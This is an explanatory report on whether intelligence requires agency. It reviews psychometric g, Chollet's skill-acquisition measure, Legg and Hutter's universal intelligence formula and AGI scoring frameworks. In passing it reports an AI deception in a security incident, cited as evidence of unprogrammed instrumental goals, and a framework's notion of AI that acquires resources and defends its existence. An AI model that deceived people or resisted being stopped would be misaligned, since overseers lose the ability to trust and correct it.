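# Whether intelligence implies agency: definitions of intelligence and why its criteria shift

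## The question and four ways to read it

Intelligence is, loosely, being good at working things out. Agency is the capacity to act in pursuit of goals, though accounts differ on what else it requires, and an agent is anything that has it. Humans have both, so for a long time few people had a practical reason to ask whether intelligence requires agency. The question now matters in practice because language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do a great deal of intellectual work well, and it is unclear whether they pursue any goals.

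Researchers disagree sharply about whether language models are intelligent. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, writes in *What is Intelligence?* (2025) that nobody expected training a mere next-word predictor to produce "a real AI", but that this seemingly happened with LaMDA, a language model Google had in 2021. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the 2024 Turing Award for work on learning by trial and error, said in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that a thing without goals is "just a behaving system" and not intelligent, and that language models have no goals. The disagreement is partly factual, since Sutton also doubts that the models can predict what will happen in the world, but a better exam score would not settle it.

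Philosophers have proposed other combinations of intelligence and agency. Luciano Floridi describes language models as agents that lack intelligence. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, rejects the claim that they lack intelligence and doubts that they are agents. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, attribute such disagreements to background assumptions that researchers often leave unstated, and see no consensus on how to decide between those assumptions.

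### Some technical background

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple numerical units joined by connections of adjustable strength. During training, the network predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the connections slightly to reduce the error. This process is repeated across trillions of words. In Millière and Buckner's example, a trained model given "To be or not to" might assign the highest probability to "be". To write, the model produces one piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process. At this stage it continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Further training on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers turns it into a chatbot.

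Millière and Buckner warn against concluding that predicting text is all a model does just because it learned by predicting text. They call this the redescription fallacy. Their warning rules out a quick dismissal, but establishing what else the model does requires experiments on the trained system.

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts to gain more of it. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way, playing against itself with no human games to copy. Developers now apply reinforcement learning to language models too, for instance by rewarding correct solutions to mathematical problems. When Patel brought up these models, Sutton conceded that a system looking for a proof can have the goal of finding it. So by Sutton's own account, the claim that language models have no goals has at least one exception.

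A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. A high score is fallible evidence of ability, because the model may have trained on the questions or learned a surface pattern that happens to correlate with the right answers.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI with the breadth of human ability, unlike a program that only plays chess. The term has no agreed definition. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell notes in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* (2024) that researchers dispute "whether it means anything coherent at all", while large companies and governments make decisions based on it.

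### Four claims in one sentence

"Intelligence implies agency" can mean at least four things, and people who argue about it often defend one and attack another.

The **definitional claim** is that having goals and acting on them is part of what "intelligent" means. Sutton holds this claim. Someone can accept it without accepting the other three. For example, a programmer in the 1970s might write a chess program's knowledge in by hand and call the program intelligent because it pursues checkmate. The programmer knows that the program learned nothing by acting, can judge its quality by reading the code, and need not expect weather-forecasting software to start pursuing goals as it improves.

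The **learning claim** is that intelligence can only be acquired by acting on the world and experiencing the results. Sutton holds this as well, which is one reason people confuse the two claims. NUS News's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports his view that truly intelligent AI would need data from experience rather than from a static store. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton give an evolutionary version, in which organisms became flexible problem-solvers by trying things and correcting their expectations, so agency had to evolve alongside intelligence. Suppose engineers freeze AlphaZero after its millions of practice games and use it only to score positions that other people send in. Someone might think that only play could have produced such good judgement, and still call the frozen scorer intelligent although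 it no longer pursues anything. A list of test positions would be enough to measure its intelligence, so it would not need to become an agent again.

The **tendency claim** is that systems that become intelligent enough tend to become agents, either through their own workings or because their builders choose to make them agents. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) discusses the first route, in which capable systems may form instrumental goals that nobody programmed but that help them reach the goals they were given. Its evidence is a deception in a publicised security incident, which it calls anecdotal. For the second route, Chai and Railton cite a survey by IBM and Morning Consult in which 99% of 1,000 developers of business AI were exploring or developing agents. The survey measures interest, and "exploring" may involve little actual development. A manager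 could accept the tendency claim alone, thinking that the company's chatbot is already intelligent although it has no goals and has learned only from text, and that exam scores are enough to judge its intelligence. The same manager might fully expect somebody to let it spend company money within the year, because assistants that can book flights sell better than those that only describe them.

If the definitional claim is true, the tendency claim is trivial, because every intelligent system would be an agent by definition. Arguing about the tendency therefore requires a measure of ability that isn't defined in terms of goals.

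The **testing claim** is about evidence: intelligence can only be measured properly by letting a system act. Engineers measure a rope's strength by loading it until it snaps, without treating carrying a load as part of what strength is. A psychologist might similarly hold that only watching a system explore an unfamiliar puzzle reveals how intelligent it is, while allowing that it could have become intelligent by reading and have no goals of its own. Mitchell argues in *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) that we lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition and could adapt methods that psychologists use on babies and animals. This argument fits the testing claim but is weaker, since improved written tests might also solve this measurement problem.

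### What would count against each claim

A condition is necessary for something if the thing never occurs without it, and sufficient if its presence guarantees the thing. Oxygen is necessary for a candle flame but not sufficient, since a room can contain oxygen without a flame. If intelligence implies agency, then agency is necessary for intelligence, which is the same as saying that intelligence is sufficient for agency. This leaves open whether agency is sufficient for intelligence. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) denies that it is, on the grounds that bacteria and the Venus flytrap have agency, as the paper defines it, without having to be intelligent. An unintelligent agent is therefore no evidence against the definitional claim, but a single intelligent non-agent would refute it.

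The learning and testing claims are also claims about necessity. Under the learning claim, a system must act to become intelligent, and under the testing claim, a test must be interactive to measure intelligence. A system that became intelligent without acting would refute the learning claim, even if it acts now. A written test that tracks intelligence as well as any interactive test would count against the testing claim.

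The tendency claim is an empirical claim about what usually happens. One highly intelligent system that never became an agent would not refute it, just as one ninety-year-old smoker who never developed lung cancer does not refute the claim that smoking causes it. The relevant evidence is how often capable systems become agents, and by what mechanism.

Experiments can provide evidence against the last three claims. The definitional claim is harder to test because it concerns the meaning of a word, and its defender can always answer a counterexample by denying that the thing is intelligent. Sutton answers this way about language models. He may be right, but when this reply is available, a counterexample only persuades people who already agree that the thing is intelligent, so the choice of cases matters.

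### Eight cases

This report returns to eight cases, each of which is awkward for at least one view of intelligence: a thermostat, a bacterium, a pocket calculator, a chess engine, a protein-structure predictor, a language model that only answers questions, the same model run as a coding agent, and a human.

A thermostat keeps a room near a set temperature and corrects for open windows, which looks like pursuing a goal. Few people would call it intelligent, and many are reluctant to call it an agent. Chai and Railton put a similar device, the motion-sensitive light switch, at the bottom of their scale because it has a fixed set of responses and not "much by way of agency". Anyone who denies that a thermostat is an agent at all has to name something that it lacks and a bacterium has.

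A bacterium swims towards food and away from poisons. It has a stronger claim than the thermostat to having a goal of its own, since it dies if it fails. Whether it is intelligent is disputed. Agüera y Arcas holds that prediction may be the whole of intelligence and that single cells predict events that affect their survival, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Is AI really ‘intelligent’?* (2026). A reader commenting on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* disagrees, saying that bacteria have goals but aren't intelligent, and that language models are intelligent even though they aren't alive.

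A pocket calculator is better than any human at long division, which people once took as a sign of intelligence, but it has no goals. Most people deny that it is intelligent. This could be because it lacks goals or because it can do only one thing, and the example alone does not show which.

A chess engine can beat any human, and it picks moves because they lead towards winning. But it deals only with positions on a chessboard, and it has no stake in the result. If that is agency, it is a very narrow kind, with a goal that someone else chose.

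DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Chai and Railton say that people do not usually consider it an agent, because it takes no action beyond predicting. Sutton treats goals as the essence of intelligence, yet The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that he lists AlphaFold among systems "capable of true creativity and true discovery". It is unclear how a system could discover things without being intelligent, or what AlphaFold's goal would be.

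A language model that only answers raises the question of whether answering is acting. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and the software around it usually draws one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that this draw is not a choice and that the model does not own its outputs as commitments. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a thing counts as having beliefs and aims if describing it that way is useful in explaining its behaviour. The paper argues that if describing AI systems as agents is useful in this sense, that is good evidence that they are agents. Sutton has also given a softer verdict, putting the fluent use of language at "like 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence" in a 2026 conversation, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models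 Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. That figure is hard to reconcile with a verdict of no intelligence at all.

The same model can be connected to a harness, software that passes it observations, memory and tools. It can then read a program's files, change some code, run the tests, read the error messages and try again until the tests pass. Sutton's list of true discoverers includes one such system, Anthropic's Claude Code. The model itself need not have changed. If agency arrived with the harness, it belongs to the combination and not to the model, and the definitional claim implies that a few pages of ordinary software turned something unintelligent into something intelligent. Some people find that absurd, while others point out that a brain without a body could not do much either.

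Humans are the only beings that everyone accepts as both intelligent and agents. They have goals, learn by acting, have bodies, and talk. They also revise what they ultimately want, whereas people still specify most of the goals of current AI agents, as Chai and Railton note. Intelligence could depend on any of these traits or none of them, and the human case can't establish which because humans have them all.

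As the linguist Emily Bender (2026) objects, programs for chess, protein folding and translation are separate systems, each built for its own purpose. Calling them all "AI" suggests one flexible learner where there are several narrow tools. The machines on this list therefore have to be assessed separately, not as stages of one technology.

### Why the moving criteria belong to the same subject

In November 2026, a fellow researcher told the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström that AI is incapable of genuine creativity because no AI has ever come up with a question of the stature of the Riemann hypothesis by itself. News of the AI proof of that hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, had broken less than a week earlier. Häggström tells the story in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (2026) and calls the researcher's argument moving the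 goalposts.

The colleague's objection is close to a demand for agency, since solving the problem is no longer enough and the machine should also have set itself the problem. It also fits the AI effect, in which people stop counting an ability as intelligence once machines have it. Something similar has happened with the Turing test, which a machine passes if its conversation is indistinguishable from a person's. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes people who accept that language models have passed but still deny that they are intelligent. If the criteria for intelligence shift as machines improve, requiring a machine to have goals of its own may be another such shift.

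Or the demand may have been there all along. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the ordinary view is that a mind needs a goal, and that the rest of the field has recently become "weird". Sutton has a commercial interest in this view, having co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from experience. But by Sutton's account, the same conviction already motivated the decision to build up reinforcement learning at the University of Alberta in 2003, long before chatbots gave anyone a reason to make the criteria for intelligence stricter. The early record is less clear for the field as a whole than for Sutton. Chai and Railton report that since the 1950s researchers have commonly described machine intelligence as matching human problem-solving, a term that can be read with or without implying that the solver wants the problem solved.

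## Definitions of intelligence that do not mention goals

Psychologists have tested intelligence for more than a century, mostly without asking what the test-takers want. If a definition based on such tests is adequate, then intelligence does not imply agency by definition, because something could meet the definition without having any goals. But a definition can depend on goals without mentioning them, so each one needs to be checked for an unstated assumption that there is an agent.

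### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that schoolchildren who did well on one mental test usually did well on the others. The table below shows this pattern with invented numbers. Each entry is a correlation, where 0 means that people's scores on one test do not help predict their scores on the other, and 1 means that they predict them perfectly.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Matrix puzzles | Digit recall |
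|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Matrix puzzles | 0.56 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Digit recall | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1 |

Every correlation in the table is positive. Spearman explained this by proposing that each test draws partly on a general factor, g, and partly on an ability specific to that test. Suppose that vocabulary correlates 0.8 with g, arithmetic and matrix puzzles 0.7, and digit recall 0.5. Multiplying any two tests' correlations with g gives the correlation between those tests, so vocabulary and arithmetic should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, as they do in the table, though real data never fit this neatly.

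Statisticians can also look for the single weighted total of test scores that captures the most variation between people. In the table, this total captures about 59% of the variation, compared with 25% if the four tests were unrelated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the figure is typically 40–60% for real test batteries.

These figures describe a group. Correlations between tests can't be calculated from one person's scores alone, and a person's g score gives their position relative to other people. Krakauer therefore separates psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a supposed single mental capacity that causes the pattern. The pattern is well established, but its cause is not. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that if each test draws on a large sample of small, independent abilities, the samples will overlap and the scores will correlate,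 even without a general ability. Another theory, mutualism, is that growth in one ability promotes growth in others, as when a child who reads well learns more words and then reads better. Either theory could explain the figures in the table above.

In 1993, after surveying decades of test data, the psychologist John Carroll arranged abilities in three layers, with g at the top, broad abilities in the middle and narrow ones at the bottom. Psychologists combined this with earlier work by Raymond Cattell and John Horn into the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. Its best-known broad abilities are fluid reasoning, which is reasoning about unfamiliar problems with little help from acquired knowledge, and crystallised knowledge, which comes from learning and experience. One reason to distinguish them is that they age differently. Fluid reasoning generally peaks and declines earlier than crystallised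 knowledge, as Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) note in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*.

### "Intelligence is what the tests test"

After the First World War, many Americans were alarmed to learn that army tests put the average adult's "mental age" at about fourteen. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), the psychologist Edwin Boring tried to calm them by explaining how little the tests showed. He wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test," meaning that psychologists should start by defining measurable intelligence as only the ability to score well on their tests.

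Boring called this a narrow definition and meant it as a starting point, to be extended as evidence came in. It had some content from the beginning, because people keep roughly the same rank when they repeat a test or take a different one. But it leaves out much of what the word ordinarily means. Boring mentions army surgeons who had the knowledge and skill the army needed but scored low on the tests, so by this definition they had little intelligence. Anyone who accepts the definition also cannot say that the tests as a whole miss something important about intelligence, because they have no independent idea of intelligence to compare the tests with.

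Boring was more careful about other species. He refused to count a rat's success in a maze as a test of intelligence until someone had shown that it correlates with other measures, because it involves a special ability for mazes as well as any common factor. By the same reasoning, a pocket calculator's skill at arithmetic does not show that it is intelligent. A person's arithmetic score is informative about intelligence because people who are good at arithmetic tend to be good at other things, which is not true of calculators.

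Researchers have run Boring's check on language models by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac tested 591 models and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation. Krakauer found 90% with 19 models and five benchmarks. These numbers are higher than the human ones, but they are weak evidence of a general ability. In a group of children aged five to fifteen, scores on all the tests would correlate strongly because older children do better at everything. Newer models similarly do better at everything, because companies build each one to improve on the last. Ilić and Gignac concluded that the benchmarks measured achievement, which is closer to crystallised knowledge, and found little evidence of fluid intelligence.

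### Scoring machines on human abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues turned the CHC hierarchy into a score for AI in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as AI with at least the cognitive breadth and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten domains, weight each at 10%, and test each with tasks adapted from the ones psychologists give people. A system that passes every test scores 100% and counts as AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

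| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The project website of Hendrycks and colleagues lists no later model, so 57% is a poor guide to where AI stands at the end of 2026. Adam Khoja, one of the paper's authors, put the chance of a publicly released model scoring above 95% at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030 in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), which he wrote with Hiscott. In a later note on that article, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. Others think AGI has already arrived, including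 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, who declared its arrival after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that Huang gave no definition or test.

Because the domains come from psychology, nobody chose them to favour or disadvantage a particular machine. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that researchers cannot narrow the list after seeing a system's results without openly revising it. This gives some protection against shifting criteria in either direction, but it does not extend to the weights, which the researchers chose themselves. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that cannot retain anything between sessions could count as generally intelligent, however well it scores elsewhere. The choice to average the ten scores matters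 a lot here. Multiplying them would give GPT-5 a total of zero, because it scored zero for memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total can mislead and recommend reporting the whole profile.

A test can also measure different abilities in people and in machines. Raven's Progressive Matrices is a widely used reasoning test in which each puzzle is a grid of shapes with one missing, and the test-taker picks the shape that completes the pattern. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models score 15 to 40 points higher when given the puzzles as text descriptions than as images. Most adults can see the shapes clearly, so their mistakes reflect their reasoning, whereas a model's mistakes may come mainly from misperceiving the picture.

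A system needs little agency to score well on the framework. Most of the tasks are questions with answers. Planning, which involves devising a sequence of actions to achieve a goal, is worth one point out of 100, and the sample task is to arrange somebody else's trip to three European cities. Adaptation, which involves working out a hidden rule from feedback on guesses, is worth another point. A system with no ability at either could still score 98%. Memory storage is worth more and requires a system that changes with experience, but something can change with experience without having goals, as a diary does. Hendrycks and colleagues also list "Self-Sustaining AI", which can run indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence, as a separate concept that could arrive before or after AGI.

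The framework describes on-the-spot reasoning as the "deliberate" control of attention, which sounds like something an agent does. But a grader sees only the answers, so a system that reached the correct ones without deliberating would still get full marks.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that tests like these measure the wrong thing. They measure skill, and a developer can buy skill at almost any task with enough training data or enough hand-written rules. Chollet proposed that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form:

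**intelligence = average, over a range of tasks, of (skill reached × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)**

Priors are the relevant information the system has before it starts the task, and experience is the relevant information it gains from practice. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that practice does not supply. It is 0 if the test only repeats the practice problems, and close to 1 if practice gives almost no help.

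Suppose two people learn bridge and both score 80 out of 100 on unfamiliar hands, with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. Both start with 10 units of relevant knowledge, but the first needs 30 units of practice and the second needs 190. The first person's result is 80 × 0.5 ÷ (10 + 30) = 1, and the second person's is 80 × 0.5 ÷ (10 + 190) = 0.2. Their skill scores are equal, but by Chollet's measure the first is five times as intelligent, at least at bridge.

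Suppose a programmer writes 190 units of bridge strategy into a program, which then needs only 10 units of practice to reach the same score. Its result is also 0.2. The program would seem the fastest learner of the three if we looked only at practice, but the formula also counts the knowledge the programmer supplied. If the examiners reuse the practice hands as the test, generalisation difficulty falls to 0 and so does everyone's result, because memorising the answers would have been enough.

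Defining intelligence as the ability to acquire skills explains, without mentioning goals, why a pocket calculator is not intelligent. It never learned long division and cannot learn anything else. By this definition, a frozen AlphaZero is not intelligent either. It plays chess very well but cannot acquire more skill, so any intelligence belonged to the training process. Someone who admires the frozen program's judgement may find this hard to accept.

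The formula is hard to use because Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest program that would produce it, which no general procedure can compute. The units in the bridge example are therefore invented, and in practice researchers approximate the idea with tests such as Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles, which give only a few examples of each new rule. It is also hard to estimate how much relevant information a language model took from trillions of words before it was given a new puzzle. It is unclear, too, whether learning quickly is a single ability. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* asks whether learning to drive in a few dozen hours, picking up a new job and finding the trick to a difficult mathematical problem are all basically the same skill.

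Chollet's definition requires learning, but it does not require an agent. Measuring skill at a task requires a standard of success, but that standard can belong entirely to the tester. People judge a thermometer by how closely it matches the real temperature, without supposing that it wants to be accurate. Similarly, a system could receive twenty worked examples, adjust itself and solve a new problem without wanting to get it right. Agency might still improve its score, since choosing its own practice might help it learn from fewer examples. By contrast, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter include achieving goals in their definition.

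### The child who does not care about the test

A child with no interest in puzzles might complete Raven's matrices because a teacher handed them out, and get nearly all of them right. Most people would say that the child reasons well. If intelligence were success at pursuing one's goals, this result would be strange evidence for it, since the child did not particularly want to get the puzzles right.

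The child probably had some goal, such as pleasing the teacher or getting the test over with, and a child with no reason to cooperate would leave the page blank. But a blank page would mean that the test had failed to measure the child's reasoning, not that the child couldn't reason. The child could also do the puzzles for praise or for a biscuit, and the ability would be the same. So the ability may not depend on the child's cooperation, even though the test does. Consistent with this, Boring reported that people who repeat a test cannot raise their scores very much, however keen they are to do well, so wanting a better score does not seem to increase the ability.

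The example of the bored child shows that a person can display intelligence without caring about the task, but not that something with no goals at all could be intelligent. The child wants other things, such as to go outside, and learned to recognise patterns over years of wanting things. A defender of the definitional claim can therefore accept the example and still insist that only a being with some goals can be intelligent.

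How much this defender is asking for depends on what counts as a goal. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) define intelligence by four properties: motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes and learning from experience. By motivation they mean ranking some states as better than others and being pushed towards the better ones. Yet they allow that an "uncaring" algorithm that only follows instructions could be intelligent if it achieves its goals effectively. On their account, the child's boredom is irrelevant, but a system that only predicts, without ranking outcomes, lacks something essential to intelligence.

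### Whether there is one thing to measure

In Arnold's (2026) interview *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, the philosopher Tim Crane says that the search for what intelligence really is rests on a mistake. He argues that "intelligent" is an evaluative word, like "moral" or "rational". People use it to praise how someone thinks or acts, and the standard varies with the context. We may call someone intelligent for being very perceptive about other people, for example, even if they are poor at mathematics. Crane says psychologists who reserve the word for IQ performance are making "a narrow stipulation". He concludes that there is no single scale with a famous philosopher at the top and a bacterium at the bottom, and that predictions of superintelligence rely on an ill-defined concept.

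A related complaint is that intelligence scores don't measure amounts. An IQ score says how far a person is above or below the average, which is set at 100. It has no zero, so a score of 140 does not mean twice the intelligence of 70. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, compares IQ to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which scratches which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. This is a good reason to distrust talk of intelligence doubling, but comparisons are still possible, just as a geologist with only the Mohs scale still knows that diamond is harder than topaz. Crane goes further and denies that people, animals and machines can even be ranked in a single order.

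Psychometricians have a good reply about people. Nobody stipulated that vocabulary would correlate with matrix puzzles, and it might not have. Krakauer also cites a study in which g scores from independently built test batteries, with tasks that look quite different, correlated at above 0.95. The scores predict education, job performance and health. A bad mathematician with great social insight is no counterexample, since correlations of around 0.5 allow for many such people. Even if IQ testing began as a stipulation, it identified something that does not depend on how anyone defines the word. Crane could accept this as a discovery about human cognitive capacities and still deny that it reveals the nature of intelligence.

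The reply is much weaker for machines. Correlations between human abilities let psychologists guess at untested abilities. A person who gets full marks in mathematics can almost certainly remember a conversation from the day before, but GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories. A psychologist who relied on the human pattern would have guessed wrong, so anyone who wants to know whether a machine has an ability has to test for it. Here Crane seems to be right that a single ranking of people and machines would depend heavily on which abilities the ranker chose to count.

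Crane's own account of intelligence requires a thinker, which may suggest agency, but it does not require a goal. If intelligence is a way of thinking or acting well, somebody has to think or act. Crane denies that chatbots have minds, because they have no single point of view on the world, but this objection concerns the lack of a thinker rather than the lack of a goal. The account does not rule out a thinker who reasons intelligently and wants nothing.

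## Definitions of intelligence as achieving goals

Several of the best-known definitions in AI research, unlike most in psychology, describe intelligence as an ability to achieve goals. This is close to the definitional claim, that having goals and acting on them is part of what "intelligent" means, but being able to achieve goals is not quite the same as having them. The difference matters when people use these definitions to argue that language models are not intelligent.

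### McCarthy's definition

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, defines intelligence in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world".

The words "computational part" separate thinking from everything else that helps people achieve goals. Suppose two people each get a jar from a high shelf. One is tall and reaches for it, relying mostly on height. The other is short and relies mostly on computation to work out which pieces of furniture would make a safe platform. Strength, money and good tools also help, but they are not part of a person's intelligence.

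McCarthy thought that intelligence comes in kinds and degrees, and he did not sort machines into intelligent and unintelligent ones. He called a program "somewhat intelligent" if it did a task impressively using well-understood mechanisms. He answered "Not yet" when asked for a solid definition of intelligence that does not depend on comparison with humans, because nobody could yet say in general which kinds of computation to call intelligent.

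McCarthy's definition concerns an ability, and people can have abilities they do not use. A retired locksmith may still be able to open safes but have no wish to. A system that could achieve many goals if it were given them seems to fit McCarthy's wording even while it has no goals.

### Legg and Hutter's definition

In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compared some seventy definitions and found that intelligence is usually a property of an agent interacting with an environment, is related to the agent's success at some goal, and depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

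Fewer of the collected definitions mention goals than this summary suggests. Nine of the 18 definitions by AI researchers use the word "goal", including Legg and Hutter's own. Only two of the 35 by psychologists do, though three more mention an end, an objective or acting purposefully. None of the 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and organisations uses the word.

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) infer that many definitions of intelligence involve goals, because they speak of succeeding or of profiting from experience, and success implies some objective. Success does need a standard, but the standard can belong to someone else, as when people judge a thermometer's accuracy. Other definitions list abilities such as reasoning and planning, which Legg and Hutter treat as means, since an agent without them would achieve fewer goals. Someone who thinks that intelligence simply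 is good reasoning could accept this and reply that achieving goals is just one use of reasoning.

### The formula

Legg and Hutter then turned their definition into mathematics. Imagine a game played in turns. On each turn the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number, and the agent sends back an action. Nobody tells the agent the rules. It has to work out from the rewards what to do, as a dog works out from treats which trick its owner wants. The agent's score, its "universal intelligence", is:

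**Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E**

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π (pi) | The agent: a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action |
| μ (mu) | An environment: a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward |
| E | The set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1 |
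| V(π, μ) | The total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ, from 0 to 1 |
| K(μ) | The complexity of μ: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of μ, which halves with every extra bit of complexity |
| Σ (sigma) | An instruction to add up the weighted rewards from all the environments |
| Υ (upsilon) | The resulting score |

Chollet also uses the measure K. Complexity is low for a string of a trillion zeros, because a short program can print it, and high for a long random string.

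The weights reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. Legg and Hutter give a more complicated formula that also produces 2, 4, 6, 8 but continues with 58, which most people would consider an unintelligent answer. Because simple environments get more weight, agents score higher on average if they try simple explanations first.

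An intelligent agent can still lose in a particular case. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner points to a series of $10 notes, asks "Yes or No?" each time, and gives the note to anyone who says yes. By the thirteenth note an intelligent player will be saying yes every time, but the questioner has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. This is why the formula uses performance across all environments, not success in any one.

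The limit of 1 on total reward addresses the problem of how to weigh early rewards against later ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another spends 80 turns exploring at 0.2 per turn and then earns 1 per turn. After 100 turns, the first has 90 points and the second has 36, but after 1,000 turns, the first has 900 and the second has 936. Which agent did better depends on how much early rewards count. Legg and Hutter leave that weighting to each environment, which can distribute its limited total early or late.

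### A worked example

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3. A specialist collects the full reward in the most complex environment and nothing in the other two. A generalist collects half the reward in each.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
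| C | 3 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.125** | **0.4375** |

The generalist scores three and a half times as much as the specialist, although the specialist is perfect at the most complex task. But a different specialist, perfect in environment A and useless in the other two, would score 0.5 and beat the generalist. The measure mainly favours doing well in simple environments. It also favours breadth, because the real sum covers infinitely many environments and any one of them usually carries only a small part of the total weight.

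Legg and Hutter's example of a specialised system is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. They rank it below a program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards after which observations. That program would play terrible chess, but it can learn something in many simple environments where Deep Blue can do nothing. Legg and Hutter also suspect that humans might not score very highly compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses. Someone who thinks humans are obviously more intelligent than those algorithms could take this as evidence that the formula measures something other than intelligence.

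### Objections to the formula

No program can compute K for every environment, so nobody can calculate a system's exact score. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition does not have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern. Nobody can check for every possible pattern, but checking for many is still useful. If mathematicians defined randomness as passing a particular list of checks, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all. Testers could similarly estimate universal intelligence by running a system in a large sample of simulated environments, with a computable measure of complexity in place of K. This is a good defence of the definition, but whoever builds the test must choose the sample and the substitute for K, choices the formula was supposed to make unnecessary.

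A more serious problem is that K depends on the programming language, or in Legg and Hutter's terms, on the "reference machine" that runs the programs. A description that is short in one language may be long in another. Suppose a different machine reverses the complexities in the example, so that A has 3 and C has 1. The specialist now scores 0.5 and the generalist still scores 0.4375, so the specialist counts as more intelligent, although neither agent has changed.

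Changing the reference machine can alter complexities by only a limited number of bits, because a program of fixed length can translate from one machine's language to the other's. In this example, however, a change of two bits is enough to reverse the ranking. Legg and Hutter admit that they have no elegant solution, but suggest using only simple reference machines and expect the choice between those to matter little for highly intelligent systems. This is reasonable for a system that does well in almost every environment, since it would score well with almost any weights, but less so for systems with very uneven abilities, such as GPT-5.

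Critics also object that the reward comes from outside the agent, whereas the real world does not give out rewards. Legg and Hutter agree that this is a simplification. In humans, the body itself judges that touching a hot stove is bad. But an agent with complete control over its own reward could always give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. They say that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that observes the environment and rewards the agent, and that they made this system part of the environment for simplicity. People do not choose to find burns painful either, so an outside source of reward need not make a goal less real.

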